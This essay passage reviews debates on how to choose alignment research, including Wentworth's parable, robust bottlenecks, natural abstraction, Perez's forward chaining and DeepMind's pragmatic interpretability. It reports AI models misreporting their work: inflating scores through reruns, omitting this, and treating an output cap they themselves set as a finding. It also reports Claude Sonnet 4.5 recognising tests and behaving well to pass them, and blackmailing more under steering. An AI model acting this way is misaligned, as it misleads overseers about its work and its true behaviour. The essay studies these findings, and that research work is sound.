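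The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and transcripts showed that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Owen and Bye judged that the descriptions of the methods weren't directly untrue, but that they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. This is very close to what Wentworth meant by slop. The researchers could catch it because they had a baseline, a human result for comparison, and a record of the models' reasoning, but they had to check each result themselves.

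Epoch AI also tested models on its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one experiment, Astra capped the length of the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models.

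Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. But Hong and colleagues had dropped a simpler task, basic chart-making, from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

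So people can already use AI research they don't understand, as long as a machine can check it. If a person has to judge the work, an expert still needs to go through it. Alignment research includes both kinds. Lean could check a theorem about an AI system, but someone would still have to decide whether the theorem's definition of "aligned" was right. As with the engineer's surgical robot, a correct proof is no use if the requirement it proves is the wrong one.

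Wentworth was right that slop would be a serious problem. Epoch's tests give less support to his stronger claim, that people can't deal with slop until they have solved the core of alignment, because Epoch's staff found these flaws by checking carefully. But they were reviewing work that was worse than their own. Greenblatt's handoff would be to systems better than any human reviewer, and the same checks might not be enough for those. The tests also didn't cover alignment research, much of which has no score to compare.

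### Waiting for Alice, or cancelling the trip

If alignment does have a central problem, nobody knows how long it will take to solve, or whether it can be solved. The commenter who proposed the Time Buyer, a friend who holds off disaster while Alice works, also suggested adding a Trip Canceler. This friend tries to persuade everyone to stay at home, so that they don't need a fully general solution, or at least to delay the trip so that Alice has time to finish. In AI policy, the equivalent would be to persuade governments and companies not to build superintelligence, or to delay it.

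Like the Time Buyer's measures, a delay doesn't have to fit Alice's eventual solution. If the friends cancel the trip, they don't need a solution. The parable leaves out that option because it assumes they are going to Los Angeles.

A delay would be useful even if Greenblatt is right that current methods can get people to a handoff, since the careful version of his plan involves a lot of slow experimental work. Carlsmith, who is much more hopeful than Wentworth about automating alignment research, also thinks that holding back AI capabilities remains extremely important. He warns that even with AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers, people might not have enough time to do the work, or might not put enough computing power, money and staff into it.

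## How does the advice differ from working backwards or stating a theory of impact?

Backchaining is standard advice for planning research, so it's odd that the friend named after it in Wentworth's story fails. He fails partly because he follows a compass bearing and never asks which roads lead to the hotel. In a parody by LessWrong user Martin Randall, the Backward Chainer phones the hotel and gets directions from each likely approach.

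The One Who Actually Thought This Through A Bit did something close to working backwards, so the parable isn't evidence against the method. She started at the hotel on her map and worked outwards to the two mountain passes, but she never committed to a single answer. Someone who asks "what has to come just before this?" and writes down one answer each time ends up with a single chain of guesses. If the chain has five links and each guess has an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole chain is right only about a third of the time.

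Working backwards to a single plan is sometimes enough. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (October 2022), Wentworth describes an American high-school student who wants to be a doctor. The student needs to do a residency first, medical school before that, and college before that. Thousands of people have taken these steps, so the student can follow the same plan. The method runs into problems when nobody has reached the goal before.

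Another commenter on the February post pointed out that alignment's goal is itself poorly specified. The friends had the address of a hotel, but a researcher who can't say precisely what an aligned AI would be like has to guess at the final step as well as the ones before it.

### Robust bottlenecks

For problems like this, Wentworth recommends looking for robust bottlenecks, which are obstacles that block many different plans. His example is someone in 1940 trying to build a solid-state amplifier, a device that uses a solid material to strengthen an electrical signal. Nobody had built one, the existing theories didn't work, and the first concrete plans had failed because of wrong assumptions that were hard to identify.

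Wentworth says he would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from strange materials, and looked for ways to see the electric fields, charge and conductivity inside them. When a result looked weird, he would have worked out which variables he had to control to reproduce it. He would also have looked for models that explained many results at once. He could have done all this without knowing which design would succeed. He thinks this work might have drawn his attention to very pure silicon and dopants (deliberate impurities), or to the surfaces between materials with different electrical properties, both of which turned out to be crucial. However, he is writing with hindsight about a hypothetical researcher.

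Wentworth still makes plans, but he treats each as a prediction about how things might go and looks for the obstacles they share. He argues that if a subproblem blocks many plans that rest on different assumptions, it will probably also block plans that rest on assumptions nobody has thought of. A researcher can therefore look for shared obstacles even when their list of possible solutions is far from complete.

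How well this works depends on how varied the list is, since plans can overlap because of real constraints or just because the same person thought of them all. If a friend sketched five routes to Los Angeles that all followed the coast through Monterey, the road from Monterey to San Luis Obispo would look very robust, even though Alice's highway wouldn't connect to it.

As a check, Wentworth suggests that people with different agendas should converge on a robust bottleneck as they make progress. He reported that the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had moved towards his main problem within about a year. This is some evidence, but it would be stronger if the three didn't all belong to the same small field.

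### Natural abstraction

That problem is natural abstraction. Wentworth wants to know which concepts a wide variety of minds would use if they learned or evolved in the same environment. His simplest example is a box of gas. Collisions between the molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time the only information that helps either a human or a superintelligence predict the gas is its total energy, volume and number of molecules.

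*The Plan* (2023), one of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his strategy, explains why he thinks this question blocks very different approaches to alignment. One approach uses interpretability to find a good goal among an AI system's own concepts, then rewrites the system's internals so that it pursues that goal. This requires knowing which parts of a network represent concepts. Researchers had tried neurons and various mathematical directions in the network's activity, but Wentworth complained that they were picking units that were easy to measure instead of discovering the natural ones.

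A second approach is to develop a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in. Wentworth wants to start with a mathematical test for finding anything in a physics simulation that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does. He suggests that about 80% of that problem is defining what counts as a copy, since no copy is perfect down to the atom. This is again a question about abstraction.

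In late 2021 Wentworth planned to aim AI systems at human values. By October 2022 he thought corrigibility, roughly a system's tendency to let people correct it, was probably a better target, if the idea turned out to be coherent, but he carried on with mostly the same research after some minor adjustments. So a robust bottleneck can be useful to someone who is unsure of the destination as well as the route. A less charitable reading is that Wentworth is judging the robustness of his own project, and researchers can usually find a reason to continue with work they like.

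Progress has been slow. *The Plan* (2025) describes natural latents as a major foothold. These are, roughly, information that many parts of a system each carry and that accounts for the connections between the parts. The energy of a gas is an example, because an observer can estimate it from many small regions. Natural latents may show which quantities belong in a law about the gas, but they show much less about what the law is. Wentworth wrote that he and his collaborators now needed the next foothold and didn't know what it would look like.

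One commenter thought this wasn't much progress, given how close Wentworth had seemed to believe he was. The commenter, who hadn't followed the work in detail since summer 2024, suspected him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory too simple to be useful. Concepts such as love and humour might depend on the particular design of human minds, in which case an AI system wouldn't naturally share them. Another commenter agreed that there hadn't been much progress, and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy.

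Choosing a robust subproblem doesn't answer this criticism. A subproblem may block every plan because it is nearly as hard as the whole problem, and a researcher who chooses it could work for decades without producing anything.

### Starting from what works

Wentworth had objected to forward chaining before he wrote the parable. In the 2024 interview *How I select alignment research projects*, the Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez described two ways of choosing projects. Working top-down, he starts with a problem and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he pursues a technique that seems to be working and figures out, in parallel or afterwards, what it might be useful for. He uses both, often within one project, and couldn't say which he uses more.

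Perez's best example of the second is a project that tested whether language models would express undesirable traits, such as a desire for power. He was paying a company to write the test questions, and each round took about a week. Frustrated, he decided one Friday to have language models write them instead, and by the end of the weekend he had a method that later produced hundreds of tests. He considers it a red flag if an experiment takes more than a day to give feedback, or if it would take a month to run the first one. He thinks junior researchers often spend too long reading critiques of every direction when they could be trying something plausible, but he warns that a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for them without a good mentor.

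In a comment below the interview, Wentworth summarised the method as "forward-chain from what seems quick and easy" while paying attention to what other people talk about. He called this a recipe for very mediocre projects that would reliably produce publications but have basically no counterfactual impact, because somebody else would probably have done something similar anyway.

The summary is a little unfair because it leaves out the top-down half. For example, Perez had explained that he was working on making models resist attacks because companies needed to solve that problem before building more powerful ones. He also sends short project proposals to colleagues, and says the most useful criticism at that stage is often that a project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded. Wentworth's complaint also differs from his 2025 one, which was that the Clever One's gas station was useless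 because it was in the wrong place. Here he objects that another friend would have found the same gas station, which could be true even if it were right beside the I-5.

Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thought some existing agendas were fairly promising but had too few people working on them, so someone who worked quickly and well could double the amount of good work on one. He agreed that his approach is wrong if no existing agenda is promising, or if the promising ones already get more work than they deserve. He suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out.

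This seems right, and it makes Perez's method a bet on a likely route, like the one Wentworth later accepted from Ruby. But the weekend experiment suggests that forward chaining can also produce general tools. Perez had seen the same trick work in an earlier project at DeepMind, where a colleague's suggestion to generate questions with a language model led to a method for finding models' weaknesses. He chose these examples himself, so they don't show how often a quick experiment produces something useful.

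### Theory of change, North Star, proxy task

Stating a theory of impact wouldn't have prevented The Clever One's mistake. She could have explained that the friends would need gas about halfway, and that her gas station in Paso Robles was about halfway. That explanation would have been sensible, but it covered only one route. Wentworth requires that a contribution still be useful when the expected account of its impact turns out to be wrong.

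Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) is a detailed attempt to tie research to a theory of change. The company's interpretability team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and now looks for problems that stand between today's models and the safe arrival of AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities). *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working in this style.

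A focused project starts with a theory of change, for example that people need to be able to evaluate how aligned future models are. The team then picks a "North Star", a more manageable goal along the way, such as stopping models from acting differently when someone is testing them. Finally, it picks a proxy task that it can carry out and measure on a current model, in this case trying to suppress a behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test.

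Anthropic had already done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, a technique called steering, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

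The 8% doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, and the DeepMind team considers such tests highly contrived. The team also raises the possibility, which it doubts, that the subtracted pattern was mixed up with concepts related to misbehaviour, so that steering caused some of what it seemed to reveal. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* noted that the steered model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

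The project does well on the first half of Wentworth's test, the choice of subproblem. Many plans for aligning AI involve testing it, and all of them need tests that the AI can't recognize as tests. The team also advises people doing exploratory research to begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks promising from several perspectives, not only under one theory of change. That advice is very close to looking for a robust bottleneck.

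The second half, whether the solution is robust, remains untested. A proxy task can show that steering works on Sonnet 4.5, and researchers can repeat it on each new model, but they can't try it on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. The team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models. It also says that trying hard to understand the most advanced systems is a strategy that will adapt if the paradigm changes. The strategy may well adapt even if a particular steering method doesn't. One commenter asked whether pragmatic interpretability belonged to any overall alignment strategy or was just a force multiplier for existing ones. A force multiplier would be a very good thing for a marginal contributor to provide, unless all the strategies it multiplies fail for the same reason.

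Proxy tasks can also expose a mistake that Wentworth's advice might encourage. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into components that people can hopefully interpret. Being able to read any part of a network would have made many other things easier, so the problem looked like an excellent robust bottleneck. But the team mostly measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the network's activity, and found it hard to say what a better score meant.

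Real tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, the best method was a steering pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but Google DeepMind decided they didn't justify so much of the field's effort. Someone who asked only whether a tool would be useful on many routes would have approved the project, and might have taken a long time to notice that it was disappointing.

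However, the Sonnet example is slightly awkward evidence for starting with a theory of change, because Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They found that it blackmailed people more in the tests. Lindsey told the DeepMind researchers that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful while he is looking for one.

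### Breakthroughs and marginalists

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected more broadly in the comments that reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and work that produces results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In a version of the claim that he called provocative, he said it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing those theories.

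The DeepMind post had partly anticipated this. It says that undirected research might produce the biggest insights and that some fraction of the field should do it, though the DeepMind researchers disagreed about how much. But it predicts that too many researchers will choose undirected research anyway because they enjoy it, so it would prefer the next person to be more pragmatic. Newton is also an example of this problem, since his curiosity led him to spend years on alchemy.

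Ngo's objection applies less strongly to Wentworth's advice, because people can recognise that many problems share an obstacle without knowing what will follow from removing it. Newton couldn't have said what people would eventually do with mechanics, but he could see that the motions of planets, tides and falling objects might have a common explanation.

Ngo also complained that a generation of AI safety researchers had a "marginalist mindset" and that whole areas of the field weren't trying to solve misalignment. He later clarified that this complaint wasn't primarily about pragmatic interpretability. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, replied that some people do think marginalist approaches can substantially reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress in the world happens that way. Shah had a stake in the argument, and the post thanks him for being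 right about many of its points first. Another commenter didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought marginalist work could still make a major difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasting scenarios were among Ngo's examples, was surprised to be included because he saw his plans as ambitious attempts to solve approximately all the problems.

Ngo came to regret the word "marginalist", which caused some of the trouble. It doesn't match Wentworth's use of "marginal", which is about whether work addresses the bottleneck. Ngo had in mind both work that matters mainly through politics, such as alarming demonstrations, and an engineering approach to making models more aligned. Most of his original examples were political. He wanted more scientific work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people could know had worked before they had to rely on it. Shah's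 examples were mostly engineering, including AI control, which tries to keep people safe even from a misaligned model, and monitoring the reasoning that models write down. He thought these could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they would.

Ngo and Shah still disagreed. Ngo accepted that engineering might reduce the risk, but thought this would involve "getting lucky", and he was unsure whether much of the field's work was good or bad even on average. He is more pessimistic than Wentworth, in whose story the unlucky friends only waste their own time. Shah agreed that any particular effort could backfire, but expected the efforts together to reduce risk substantially.

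Shah also found it strange that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He argued that if the outcome could go either way, many things should be able to improve the odds, including engineering. He acknowledged exceptions. People might be practically unable to tell which changes are improvements, or the future might be almost certainly fine or almost certainly terrible, without anyone knowing which. Still, his argument is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks that alignment could easily succeed or fail and that nearly all small contributions are worthless.
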